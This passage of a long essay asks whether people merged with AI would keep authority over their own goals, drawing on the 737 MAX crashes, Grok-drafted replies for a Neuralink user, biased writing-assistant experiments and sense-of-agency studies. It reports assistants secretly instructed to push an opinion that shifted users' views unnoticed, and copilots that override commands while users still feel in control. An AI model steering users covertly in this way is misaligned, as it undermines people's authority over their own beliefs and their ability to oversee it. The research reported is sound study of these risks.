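Another pair of switches would have cut power to the trim motor. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit. They used those switches and landed safely. The machine had not changed between the two flights, but only the first crew used the override.

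Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

By the time of the second crash, on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines which switches to use. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them to cut the power. That left only a hand wheel for adjusting the stabiliser, and the crew could not turn it because the aircraft was flying so fast. They appear to have restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

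In terms of the inequality above, the Lion Air crew ran out of time while still working out what was wrong. The Ethiopian crew had a good idea of what was wrong, but the action left to them was too weak. A realistic override test would therefore give the people who will depend on the override a fault they don't expect, with other alarms sounding. It would time them from the start of the fault and check that the machine stays stopped.

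MCAS also did badly on answerability. It responded to one faulty sensor and not to what the pilots were plainly trying to do. The people who knew most about it were on the ground and had misjudged how pilots would react.

### Where a goal comes from

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. In *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, Tangermann describes how Smith answered questions on the social network X by giving Grok some text and asking it to write full answers. Smith could override Grok because he could read a draft before posting it, and he accepted responsibility for the result, saying, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

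The origin of the content is less clear. One reply described how the cursor "acted like a drunk mouse" early on. Readers would take that as Smith's memory of learning to use the implant, and only he can say whether it is accurate. When a friend asked for gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith looked through the AI's options and picked a message, written in his own voice, that suggested a bouquet of carrots. He openly said that the idea wasn't his. Tangermann notes that Musk controls Neuralink, X and the company that makes Grok, and asks whether Musk could influence Smith's answers, though the article contains no evidence that he has.

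Experiments show that such influence is possible. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the early large language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling participants, the researchers gave some of them an assistant instructed to argue that social media is good and others one instructed to argue that it is bad.

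People writing with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. Convenience explains part of this, because the effect was larger among people who wrote quickly. But those who spent four to six minutes on the task, plenty of time to write five sentences, also moved towards the assistant's side.

Participants' stated opinions also shifted, though by less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The researchers put the shift at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. The first shift would give the average person with the favourable assistant a more favourable opinion than about 59% of the people who wrote alone. Only 10% of participants who already agreed with their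 assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

The design has weaknesses. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions beforehand, and they measured the effect straight after the task, so it may have faded within days. They also made the bias strong on purpose and chose a topic on which few people have fixed views.

In a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others at Cornell University ran two experiments on several societal issues, with 2,582 people in total. The preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports that opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and moved further than when people read the same suggestions as ordinary text. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important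 topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and reports that it appeared even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. About three-quarters of participants found the biased suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Naaman told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not help.

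Advice given openly by a machine can also strongly influence people's decisions. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that had learned and amplified a slight bias in earlier participants' answers. They changed their answers in 33% of trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of trials where it agreed. Because they had answered before seeing the AI's answer, the researchers could tell which judgements it had changed.

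### How machine influence differs from advice and habit

Advocates of merging can fairly reply that parents, teachers, friends, advertisers and unchosen habits also shape what people want. If any outside influence meant that a person had not decided, nobody would ever have decided anything. The experiments also don't show that a machine influences people more than another person would. Jakesch and colleagues had no group that wrote with an opinionated human partner, who might have influenced people just as much.

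The origin test therefore needs a narrower standard than freedom from influence. One possible standard is whether the person would keep the goal after learning where it came from. Someone who learns that the carrots were the AI's idea and still likes them has made the idea their own. But in Williams-Ceci's experiments, people kept their new opinions after a warning, and their answers alone can't show whether they had thought the matter over and agreed or whether the influence was hard to undo.

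A better test is whether the influence worked through reasons the person can state and check. A good adviser gives arguments that the client can repeat to someone else for a second opinion. The writing assistants also supplied arguments, but these cannot explain the whole effect, because the same words influenced people less when they simply read them.

Habits also work without stated reasons, but no outsider can reset a habit. A company can change an assistant's suggestions overnight for everyone who uses it, and Jakesch and colleagues needed only a line or two of hidden instructions to reverse their assistant's opinion. If millions of people depend on the same assistant, one such change could move all of them in the same direction, whereas human advisers disagree with one another.

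By these standards, an AI's influence counts against the person's authority when the person can't detect it, can't reconstruct the reasons for it, and would have ended up with a different goal if someone else had chosen the settings. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he uses an AI, according to Science News Explores, so that the "seed" of the text is his. A brain interface could similarly record what the user wants before it offers suggestions, so that the user could compare the two later.

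A closer union would make this precaution more important and harder to take. In the writing experiments, suggestions appeared in grey and people pressed a key to accept them, so they could see which words came from the machine. A decoder that expands a half-formed thought into a full sentence doesn't mark the machine's words unless its designers add that feature. If an AI's solution felt to its owner like "I got it", as Wait But Why imagined, the owner could not run the origin test. Someone else would have to change the machine's suggestions and see whether the owner's goals changed with them.

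Premise 3 is therefore most secure for short tasks whose results the user can see, such as picking up a cube or opening a website. The table shows how each case does on each test.

| Case | Substitution | Override | Origin | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NI-ACT's simulated robot | Passes; it followed 13 of 16 swapped signals | Fails; the goal stays fixed for the whole run | Not tested | Not tested, because there was no user |
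| Speech decoder with a language model | Passes for most sentences; can fail when context favours the opposite | Good for text, poor in a live call | The user supplies the message and the model some of the words | Good if the user can check the text |
| Replies that Grok drafts for Smith | Passes; he picks among options | Passes; he can read drafts before posting | Mixed; some ideas come from the AI | Good; he accepts responsibility |
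| Grok agent directed by implant | Probably passes for the command, less so for details | Uncertain; a silent "stop" relies on the same decoder | Probably passes when the user thinks of the task | Weaker as tasks get longer |
| Biased writing assistant | Passes; users can write what they like | Passes; users can reject suggestions | Partly fails; opinions move towards the assistant's side | Weak; most users don't see the bias |
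| 737 MAX in the two crashes | Fails; the nose went down against the pilots' commands | Fails, although the switches existed | Passes; the pilots' goals were their own | Fails; MCAS followed a faulty sensor, and its designers misjudged how pilots would react |

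## How much control users of assistive robots feel and want

Premise 4 is that people in a coupled system would notice if their intentions no longer determined what it does. This protects them only if losing control feels different from having it and they care enough to take it back. Experiments with assistive robots offer evidence on both points. People usually feel less in control as a robot takes over more of a task, and they can detect fairly small changes. But many accept the loss when little is at stake or when steering the robot themselves is exhausting.

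### Measuring the sense of agency

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action. In the comparator model, one leading account of this feeling, people compare the result they expected from an action with what happens, and a large enough mismatch weakens the feeling. For example, someone who pushes a joystick left and sees the robot's arm go right feels that something else is moving it.

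*Sense of agency in joint action* distinguishes people's considered judgements about who was in control from a less reflective feeling of control. Researchers measure the judgements by asking people to rate how far they agree with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." These ratings are easy to collect and capture what a user might complain about. However, people may give the answer they think the researchers want, and *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that asking the question may alter the experience.

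Researchers often measure the less reflective feeling of control through intentional binding, in which the time between an action and its effect feels shorter. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002), nine people watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds and pressed a key whenever they liked. A tone sounded a quarter of a second after the press, and they reported where the clock hand had been at the press or at the tone. Compared with trials that had only a key press or only a tone, they placed the press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the gap felt 61 milliseconds shorter. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made participants' hands twitch, the gap between the twitch and the tone felt 58 milliseconds longer.

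Participants in such an experiment never answer a question about control, so they can't easily tailor their answers. But it is unclear whether binding measures agency. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites later studies that found similar binding without intended actions, which suggests that it may come from seeing one event as the cause of another. In *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, binding did not correlate with scores on an agency questionnaire. Binding also varies with delay. In a second experiment by Haggard and colleagues, the shift in the tone's perceived time fell from 97 milliseconds to 11 as the delay grew from 250 milliseconds to 650. A brain interface with a long lag might therefore produce little binding even if its user had full control.

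Both methods record only the user's experience, so neither can show who actually controls a device. To test premise 4, researchers have to change the machine's real share of control and see whether the user's experience changes with it.

### How assistance changes felt control

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested shared control with 24 people from a university research pool, none recruited for having a disability. Participants used a joystick to guide a robotic arm to objects on a table. The system blended the direction of the user's command with the direction the machine had calculated, giving the machine a weight between 0 and 1. For most of the way, the joystick still controlled the arm's speed, so the arm stopped when the user let go, even at a weight of 1.

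In one part of the study, participants guided the arm to a small can in five pairs of attempts, without knowing the machine's weight. After each pair, they said which attempt had involved more help and rated their sense of agency in the second one. Their ratings fell as the machine's weight rose, while the arm's path became shorter. Across all the ratings, a stronger sense of agency correlated with a longer path (0.52). Some attempts with a lot of help came close to the shortest path and were still rated above neutral, so the trade-off wasn't strict.

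Participants could usually tell two attempts apart if the machine's weight differed by 0.2 or more. When it differed by 0.1, most of them thought the attempts were equal. This supports premise 4 for sudden changes but not for slow ones. A system that raised its own weight by 0.1 each month could go from no authority to full authority in ten months without any single step that most users would notice. Some would surely notice the total change, but the study didn't test gradual increases.

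Collier and colleagues also suggest that a robot could estimate felt control while it works by measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's actual movement. Suppose the user commands a move forward and the machine commands an equally fast move to the right. With equal weights, the arm goes 45 degrees off the user's course, and with a machine weight of 0.75, it goes about 72 degrees off. Larger average angles went with lower ratings. But if the user and the machine command the same direction, the angle is zero whatever the weights are. By this measure, users feel a loss of control when the machine's commands differ from theirs, so a machine whose commands usually match theirs could hold nearly all the authority without their feeling it.

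Help can increase users' sense of control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people operated two robotic arms to do jobs such as putting test tubes in a rack. Ten worked unaided, ten got help based on the geometry of the task, and ten got help when software judged that they were frustrated, stressed or tired. Although the machine took over one arm completely while helping, average ratings of overall control were 5.8 out of 10 without help, 6.5 with help based on geometry and 7.4 with help based on mood. The groups were small, and the researchers reported no significance test for these differences. Participants may have been rating their success, since their sense of mastering the task rose in the same order while their ratings of how directly the arms responded hardly differed. Some missed the on-screen notices of the machine's help because they were concentrating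 on the camera view.

### What people with disabilities prefer

Researchers often cite a study of people with spinal cord injuries as evidence that users want control more than performance. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned ten people to one of two ways of controlling a robotic arm, then trained and tested them weekly for three weeks. One group steered the gripper themselves. The other clicked on an object in a video image, and the arm fetched it. The automatic mode took much less effort, but by the end both groups took about the same time to retrieve objects. According to *Clinical Activities*, from the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, the manual group was about as fast as the automatic group for objects at counter height but slower for objects near the floor.

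Automation didn't make people more satisfied in a study by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*. On a scale from −3 to 3, satisfaction averaged 2.19 in the manual group and 2.00 in the automatic group. This is weak evidence that users prefer manual control, because each person used only one mode and the researchers reported no significance test for the difference, which is less than a third of the automatic group's standard deviation.

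In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.9). In the manual group, the correlation was only −0.3 and not statistically significant. People seemed to forgive their own mistakes more readily than the robot's. In later interviews, users saw benefits in the robot's autonomy but also liked being in charge in the manual mode.

In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (2024), ten people recruited at a sports event for veterans used a robotic arm to make popcorn, once with software doing the fine movements and once with only a joystick. On a third attempt, they could ask a researcher playing the part of the software to take over at any point. Seven people liked the joystick best, even though it was slower and significantly more demanding mentally, and the other three preferred help on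 request. One participant felt independent because "my hand is on the joystick", even though the robot did the moving. Another replied "I'm not a coward" when told that the command for help could be "robot takeover".

The veterans were probably unusual. The event attracts competitive people, and eight of the ten could already drink from a cup unaided. They also had better use of their arms than most owners of robotic arms. One of them suggested that a friend with a more severe injury might benefit more from the automation.

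*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for that suggestion. Ten people with mobility impairments, most of them with spinal cord injuries, ate fruit from a fork held by a robot. In the version with the least autonomy, they chose how the fork would pick up each piece, how it would approach their mouth and when. In other versions, the robot made one of these decisions. The researchers found no statistically significant preference between the versions, either among these ten or among eight others who watched videos. But among the ten, the six with the most severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings on questions about autonomy than the other four. One of the six disliked going step by step. That participant wanted to give a single command and control the robot's speed, and wanted "the robot to decide everything else".

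Even the least autonomous version left all the movements to the robot. One participant, an experienced user of a robotic arm without automation, estimated that picking up one piece of fruit with that arm and bringing it to his mouth took about 45 minutes, 30 times as long as the study's trials took on average (1.5 minutes). At that speed, controlling the arm directly for every bite would leave little time for anything else.

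Disability alone therefore doesn't predict how much control people want. Most of the veterans chose the joystick, while people with less movement valued automation more. People without disabilities also differ. Collier and colleagues gave their 24 participants a dial that set how much weight the machine's input had, told them that speed didn't matter, and recorded 192 attempts to grasp a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average weight was close to 1 in 20.3% of attempts and 0 in only 4.7%. It stayed at or near 0.5, where the dial started, in just over half.

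Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, had 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, adjust the assistance until it suited them. All of them found a setting they were content with. People in the study accepted help but, as Collier and colleagues point out, chose settings that performed worse than the best available one, even after they had tried it.

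### Risk and who programs the robot

The studies so far measured how people felt while operating a robot. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead asked 21 adults aged 18 to 34, recruited at an American university, to imagine using four household robots. Participants watched a short video, read a description of each robot and rated how much agency they would have. The table shows predictions, on a scale from 1 to 5, from a statistical model the researchers fitted to these ratings.

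| Robot | Who determines its actions | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Steered remotely by the user | The user | 3.4 |
| Acts by itself after learning from the user's demonstrations | The user, through teaching | 2.5 |
| Acts by itself using the maker's program | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Steered remotely by a hired professional | The professional | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the professional |

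Yang and colleagues conclude that involving a third party reduces people's sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy does. This could matter for merging with AI, because the company that makes an AI usually trains and updates it. An AI that learned mainly from its user might feel more like an extension of that person.

However, the one-point difference may partly reflect other features in the robots' descriptions. The robot that learns from demonstrations came with a controller that let the user take over if its behaviour was unsatisfactory. The robot with the maker's program was described without one, and participants read that it might start chores without a command. Participants also knew who controlled each robot only because the researchers told them.

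People's preferences changed with the stakes. For watering plants or fetching the mail while the owner was away, they most often favoured the two robots that act on their own. For feeding a dog or playing board games with an ill mother, they most often wanted to steer the robot themselves, and some preferred a hired person to any automation. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, most people ranked the robot they steered themselves first and the fully autonomous one last. They also wanted more involvement when a robot was helping them than when a person was helping.

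### When people hand over control

Even people who like to be in charge sometimes ask for help. Seven of the veterans did so during their third attempt at making popcorn. Three couldn't see well enough to judge the arm's position. Others had tried several times and given up, had grown tired, or wanted to avoid spilling the kernels. Several veterans thought of automation as a backup for when they felt ill or got stuck. The seven asked for help at different stages of the task, so a designer could not have predicted from the task alone when to offer it.

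Help is also more attractive when the input device is hard to use. *Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving* (Padmanabha, Majidi and Erickson, 2025) describes a week in which Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and cannot speak, steered a robot around his home with head movements. He could switch on software that lined up the gripper with an object, which cut the time he took to fetch a drink can by 70% and lowered his ratings of mental demand and effort by four points each on a seven-point scale. The researchers had the software move only some of the robot's joints so that he would still feel in control. Evans is one person, but brain interfaces can be at least as hard to use. The paralysed man in the UCLA study never managed to place a block without the copilot.

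People also seem willing to accept some mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked participants how often an autonomous feeding robot could fail before they would object. On average, they would tolerate failures in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and about 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth.

It is less clear whether people delegate more as they come to trust a machine. In Yang and colleagues' model, trust in a third party raised the predicted sense of agency by 1.25 points, but the participants were only imagining a stranger's help. Some owners of robotic arms favour automation for tasks they repeat often, which suggests that the appeal of doing everything manually fades. But practice also made manual control easier for Kim's participants, which could lead people to delegate less. Three weeks of weekly sessions are too short to show whether years of reliable help would lead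 people to stop checking.

### Whether users of a merged system would resist losing authority

Advocates of merging can find support in these experiments. Users can feel a moderate increase in a machine's share of control, many will work harder to keep their own share, and they want control most when a mistake could hurt someone. They also resist a machine that is clearly doing the wrong thing. In the experiment by Belsare and colleagues, people pushed harder when the arm steered toward an object they didn't want.

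That resistance depended on their seeing the arm go the wrong way. In most of these experiments the robot helped with a goal the user already had, so people felt a loss of control over how to reach it. A merged AI could change the goal itself, or the information a person uses to choose one, without any visible movement in the wrong direction. The biased writing assistants influenced people's opinions this way, and most users thought the suggestions were balanced. Even a physical error can go unnoticed if it looks like normal behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately made their robot wait five seconds after a participant's mouth had opened, and no participant perceived the delay as an error.

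Convenience can also lead people to give up control they know they have. Delegating a task doesn't by itself end someone's authority, provided they can take the task back. Delegating the plants and keeping the allergy snack is sensible, but a person has to know which tasks are risky to make that choice. Yang and colleagues wrote the danger into their scenarios, whereas someone who relies on an AI to handle a prescription may learn of a dangerous drug interaction only if the AI mentions it.

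Staying in charge would also mean giving up more as the AI became more capable. The veterans put up with a slower joystick for a task that lasted minutes. A person who insisted on directing each step of work that an AI could finish thousands of times faster would give up far more than the veterans did. People would need a strong reason to keep control under those conditions, and pride in doing things by hand might not be enough.

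A system that acts only on request would preserve more of the user's authority and suit people who think of automation as a backup. But making requests also takes effort, and even this safeguard can be weakened for convenience, as happened when Neuralink's speech decoder began starting by itself.

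## Feeling in control without being in control

Users can often feel a robot taking over part of a movement. Premise 4 requires that they would also notice whenever their intentions stopped determining what the system does. Experiments suggest that people do notice when a device does something they plainly didn't intend. But when the result is what they wanted and comes at about the right moment, they often believe they caused it, even if a computer corrected or ignored their commands. Current brain interfaces make this mistake easy because they are so slow and unreliable that users learn to judge their control by the results.

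### Two accounts of the feeling

In the comparator model, the brain uses a copy of the command it sends to the muscles to predict what the person will see and feel, then compares that prediction with what happens. Researchers have used the model to explain why some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force controls their movements.

In 1999, the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed that people infer that their thoughts cause their actions, rather than perceiving it directly. People make this inference when a thought comes just before an action (priority), the thought fits the action (consistency) and no other cause is apparent (exclusivity). To test this, Wegner and Wheatley had a participant and a confederate jointly move a cursor over a screen full of small objects and stop every so often, while the participant heard words through headphones. On some rounds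 the confederate secretly forced the stop, for example on a swan. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended to stop there if they had heard "swan" a few seconds before the stop than if they had heard it half a minute before or just after.

*The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes a later experiment by Wegner's team. People stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them stretched out both arms and made a series of movements. Those who heard an instruction before each movement reported some control over the helper's hands.

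Under both accounts, the feeling of control can be mistaken. Comparing a result with a prediction can show that the result was expected, but not what produced it. If a machine closes a person's hand just when they expect it to close, the result matches the prediction. A machine that predicts what someone wants and does it in time also meets all three of Wegner and Wheatley's conditions, provided its part stays hidden. People can also make the opposite error, because a device that follows every command after a long delay may not feel under control.

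James Moore and Paul Fletcher's theory of cue integration combines the two accounts by proposing that people use both kinds of evidence and weight each by its reliability. Someone using a responsive joystick can compare each push with the movement that follows, but if the joystick responds late, they have to rely more on whether the task is going well.

### Help that people mistake for their own skill

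Wen and colleagues tested what happens when the two kinds of evidence conflict. Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square by pressing a left or right key. Each press turned the dot by 10 degrees after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, if the dot was already heading roughly toward the square, the computer secretly ignored any press that would have turned it away. After each trial, the students rated their control from 1 to 9.

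At the shortest delay, 100 milliseconds, the program discarded about 32% of presses, and its help made no difference to how much control the students felt. At the two longer delays it discarded about 44% and 50%, yet the students felt more in control with the help than without it. Only one student noticed that the dot often failed to respond while it was heading for the square, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the dot would sometimes be out of their control.

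In a statistical model of the ratings, the help made the students feel more in control only by improving their performance. But the students still compared their commands with the movements. With help and a 400-millisecond delay, they performed at least as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, yet they felt less in control.

The computer ignored only mistaken presses, and every student wanted to reach the square, so in one sense the program served them well. But if a student had wanted to move the dot somewhere else, the program would have blocked many of the necessary turns. Students therefore gave higher ratings when they had less power to produce a different outcome, and deciding requires that power.

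In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue, and the colour on arrival determined whether the trial counted as a success or a failure. Their movements were nearly the same in both cases, but they reported more control after successes. Learning the outcome at the end of the action changed how much control they thought they had had during it.

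Similar corrections work on where a person's hand appears to be. In a virtual reality experiment, participants followed a path with a ball that they believed marked their hand's position. But the software drew the ball halfway between the hand's real position and the correct one. According to *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements*, this made people feel more in control.

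### Brain interfaces that ignore the brain

When someone moves a cursor by imagining a hand movement, the hand stays still, so nearly all the feedback comes from the cursor. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) trained 15 people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping the left or right hand, while an EEG cap recorded their brain activity. The researchers then delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds or moved it at random. For eight participants, they also reversed its direction in some trials. After each trial, participants said whether they had felt in control.

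Those eight said yes 84% of the time when the cursor followed the decoder without added delay, and 58% of the time at the longest delay. When the cursor moved the opposite way, they said yes in 20% to 34% of trials. These differences fit the comparator model. But when the cursor moved at random, the full group said yes 39% of the time on average, with large differences between individuals.

People's sense of control depended on how often the cursor went the way the researchers had asked for. When it did so roughly two-thirds of the time, people were equally likely to say they were or weren't in control, whether the cursor was following their brain activity, reversing it or ignoring it. How well the decoder read that activity explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation in their answers. If the decoder misread someone and the reversal happened to send the cursor the right way, that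 person tended to feel in control.

Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, went further and disconnected the interface. They trained 30 healthy people to close a virtual hand by imagining squeezing their own. In a third of the 300 trials that followed, the interface worked. In the rest, the hand closed three to five and a half seconds after the cue to begin, regardless of the brain signal. On average, participants rated how far they had generated the movement at 5.75 out of 9 in these sham trials and 5.57 in the real ones, a difference well within chance. When the researchers explained this afterwards, all 30 said they hadn't been aware of the sham trials.

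The averages are slightly less striking than they look because the researchers asked participants to treat 5 as the midpoint and use the whole scale, which would pull the averages for both kinds of trial toward the middle. The sham also worked because a real EEG interface needs several seconds of sustained effort, so participants had learned to accept a hand that closed at an unpredictable moment. A fast implant would make random timing easier to spot. But a machine could detect when its user wanted something and act at that moment, regardless of what the user wanted.

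False successes can affect users' real skill as well as their sense of control. *Mine Works Better* reviews several experiments in which brain interfaces gave feedback that made users' performance look better than it was. In one, people rated their agency over a robot's movements at 3.1 out of 7 when it responded to 80% of their attempts, and at 4.6 when researchers added enough false responses to reach 90%. In another, inflated feedback improved control for people who had started out badly but worsened it for people who had started out well. Making an interface feel more responsive could therefore make some users worse at controlling it.

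### Muscles that move before their owner

Researchers can also manipulate the timing of body movements. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, attached electrodes to the forearms of 12 people whose task was to tap a target on a screen as soon as it appeared. A brief pulse of current made the ring finger tap by itself. They delivered the pulse at times ranging from 200 milliseconds before the target appeared to 400 milliseconds after, and asked participants to rate each tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

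Pulses that came as the target appeared made people very fast, but the average rating was 1.25. Pulses that came about 300 milliseconds later scored 6.81 and saved no time. Between the two, felt agency fell along a curve that the researchers fitted to everyone's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

felt agency = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.017 × (g − 77.6))),

where g is the number of milliseconds by which the pulse beat the person's usual reaction. The curve gives 0.79 when the pulse saves no time, 0.49 when it saves 80 milliseconds and 0.20 when it saves 160. There is no sharp point at which an action stops feeling like one's own. One participant said of taps that had earned the top rating, "I did not notice that I was moved by the EMS", meaning the electrical muscle stimulation.

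A second group of 12 received the pulse 160 milliseconds after the target, which the first study suggested would save about 80 milliseconds. They felt significantly more agency than when the pulse came with the target, but less than when a weak current only tingled and they tapped unaided. Their taps were no faster than when the researchers told them to relax and let the current do everything, so the timing of the taps depended mainly on the current. But the average agency rating in the relaxed condition was only 1.1, so people felt responsible for a movement they hadn't started only if they had been about to make it.

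Kasahara and colleagues deliberately gave participants no choice about what to do, so the machine controlled only the timing of their taps. Tajima and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Touch is This?*, added a choice. Participants answered two-option questions by tapping with either hand, while the current pushed one hand toward the right or the wrong answer. When person and machine gave the same answer, people were more inclined to attribute the tap to themselves if the answer was correct. When the two disagreed, people attributed the tap to whichever had been faster. An AI that usually agrees with its user would thus get few complaints, and the user would take much of the credit for its good answers.

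### Mismatches that an implant user caught

The best evidence for premise 4 comes from a man with tetraplegia who had used an implant in his motor cortex for two years. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, asked him to open or close his hand, or bend or straighten his thumb. The decoder identified the attempted movement, and electrodes on his forearm made his muscles carry out either that movement or its opposite. A screen covering his hand showed a virtual hand, which could also make either movement.

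When only the virtual hand moved, the participant said he had generated the movement in 94% of trials if it matched his command and in 5% if it was the opposite. When only his real hand moved, the figures were 98% and 9%. In a third experiment, both hands moved, and sometimes their movements differed.

| Virtual hand he saw | Real hand he felt | Said he had generated the movement |
|---|---|---|
| As commanded | As commanded | 100% |
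| Opposite | As commanded | 69% |
| As commanded | Opposite | 52% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 8% |

Sight didn't dominate here as it had in the study by Evans and colleagues, because this man could also feel his hand move. Bodily feedback gives a person a second check on the machine. An AI that drafts messages or carries out tasks on a computer wouldn't provide that feedback.

Bertoni and colleagues reanalysed the trials in which sight and touch disagreed. Which of the two was correct explained very little of the variation in the participant's answers. The timing of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex (about eight cycles a second), measured a quarter of a second before the hand moved, predicted them better. This is a correlation in one person, though the team found a similar pattern in the healthy volunteers. It suggests that when the evidence is mixed, whether people feel in control depends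 partly on the state of their brain before they have a result to judge.

Serino and colleagues tested whether users notice a wrong result, while the sham trials tested whether users notice when a correct result has the wrong cause. People did well on the first test and very badly on the second, but premise 4 requires them to do well on both.

### What patients say about their implants

Laboratory ratings cover a few seconds at a time. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had lived with an implant that warned them of seizures. It learned each person's brain patterns and displayed the risk on a handheld unit so that they could take medication or get somewhere safe, but it did not stimulate the brain or move the body.

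Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control. One said that the device "became me" and that with it "nothing could stop me". The fifth ignored the warnings and carried on as before. The sixth had never thought of herself as epileptic, and her device was "always beeping and always red". It made her feel that she "had no control", and she became depressed.

The users made every decision themselves, so neither their empowerment nor their distress shows that the implant had gained or lost authority over them. Some of the empowerment was probably accurate, since a person who knows that a seizure is unlikely can take a bath more safely. But Gilbert and colleagues classed one patient's feeling that nothing could stop her as a distorted view of her abilities. They also warned that interviews can't establish whether such accounts are accurate, and that patients may become estranged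 from themselves without noticing.

Implants that stimulate the brain raise the same difficulty. Gilbert's team had earlier studied 17 people with deep brain stimulation, which sends current into the brain to treat illness. Those who had felt most alienated by their illness before surgery felt most estranged from themselves afterwards. How an implant feels therefore depends on the user's history as well as on what the device does.

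Designers can also make a machine feel more like part of the body without giving its user any more control. In *Breathe with Me* (Wald, Maimon and colleagues, 2025), 26 people used a game controller to operate a robotic arm that rose and fell slightly in time with either their own breathing or a recording of somebody else's. The controls were the same in both conditions. People felt more strongly that the arm belonged to their body when it moved with their own breathing, and most preferred it that way.

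### Why help sometimes lowers felt control

These results seem to conflict with the finding of Collier and colleagues that people feel less in control as a robotic arm does more of the steering. Cue integration can explain how the same amount of help might have opposite effects. In a simple version,

felt control = w × match + (1 − w) × success,

where match is how well the movement fits the person's commands, success is how well the task is going, and w is how much the person can rely on the first of these. Suppose that help lowers match from 0.9 to 0.6, because the machine overrides some commands, and raises success from 0.5 to 0.9. With a crisp joystick and w at 0.8, felt control falls from 0.82 to 0.66. With a slow, noisy interface and w at 0.3, it rises from 0.62 to 0.81. The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where help raised felt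 control only when the dot responded late.

The visibility of the help probably matters for a related reason. Collier's participants knew about the help, had to compare how much of it they were getting, and could watch the arm leave the course they had set. Wen's students didn't know about the help, and the program only left out some turns, never turning the dot against them. But the ratings in the experiment by Liang and colleagues suggest that help given openly can also raise people's sense of control.

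For users to feel in control, the help also has to fit their goal. Belsare's participants fought an arm that headed for the wrong object, and Serino's participant disowned nearly all the reversed movements. The same applies to opinions, as people who already agreed with their biased writing assistant seldom noticed its slant.

Finally, the help has to arrive in time, but the acceptable delay depends on the device. People notice delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds in their own movements, while delays of under a second made no difference to Evans's participants. *Removal of proprioception by BCI raises a stronger body ownership illusion* describes people who felt agency over a humanlike robot despite a long delay, and attributes this to how strongly they intended the movement.

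An AI copilot could easily satisfy all these conditions. It works in the background, aims at what the user appears to want, and acts within the delay the user already expects from the decoder. It may also make choosing easier. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* reports three experiments in which people felt less control when the task made it harder to choose what to do. If making a choice easier also makes people feel more in control, a copilot that offered one obvious option could strengthen that feeling while leaving the user less to decide.

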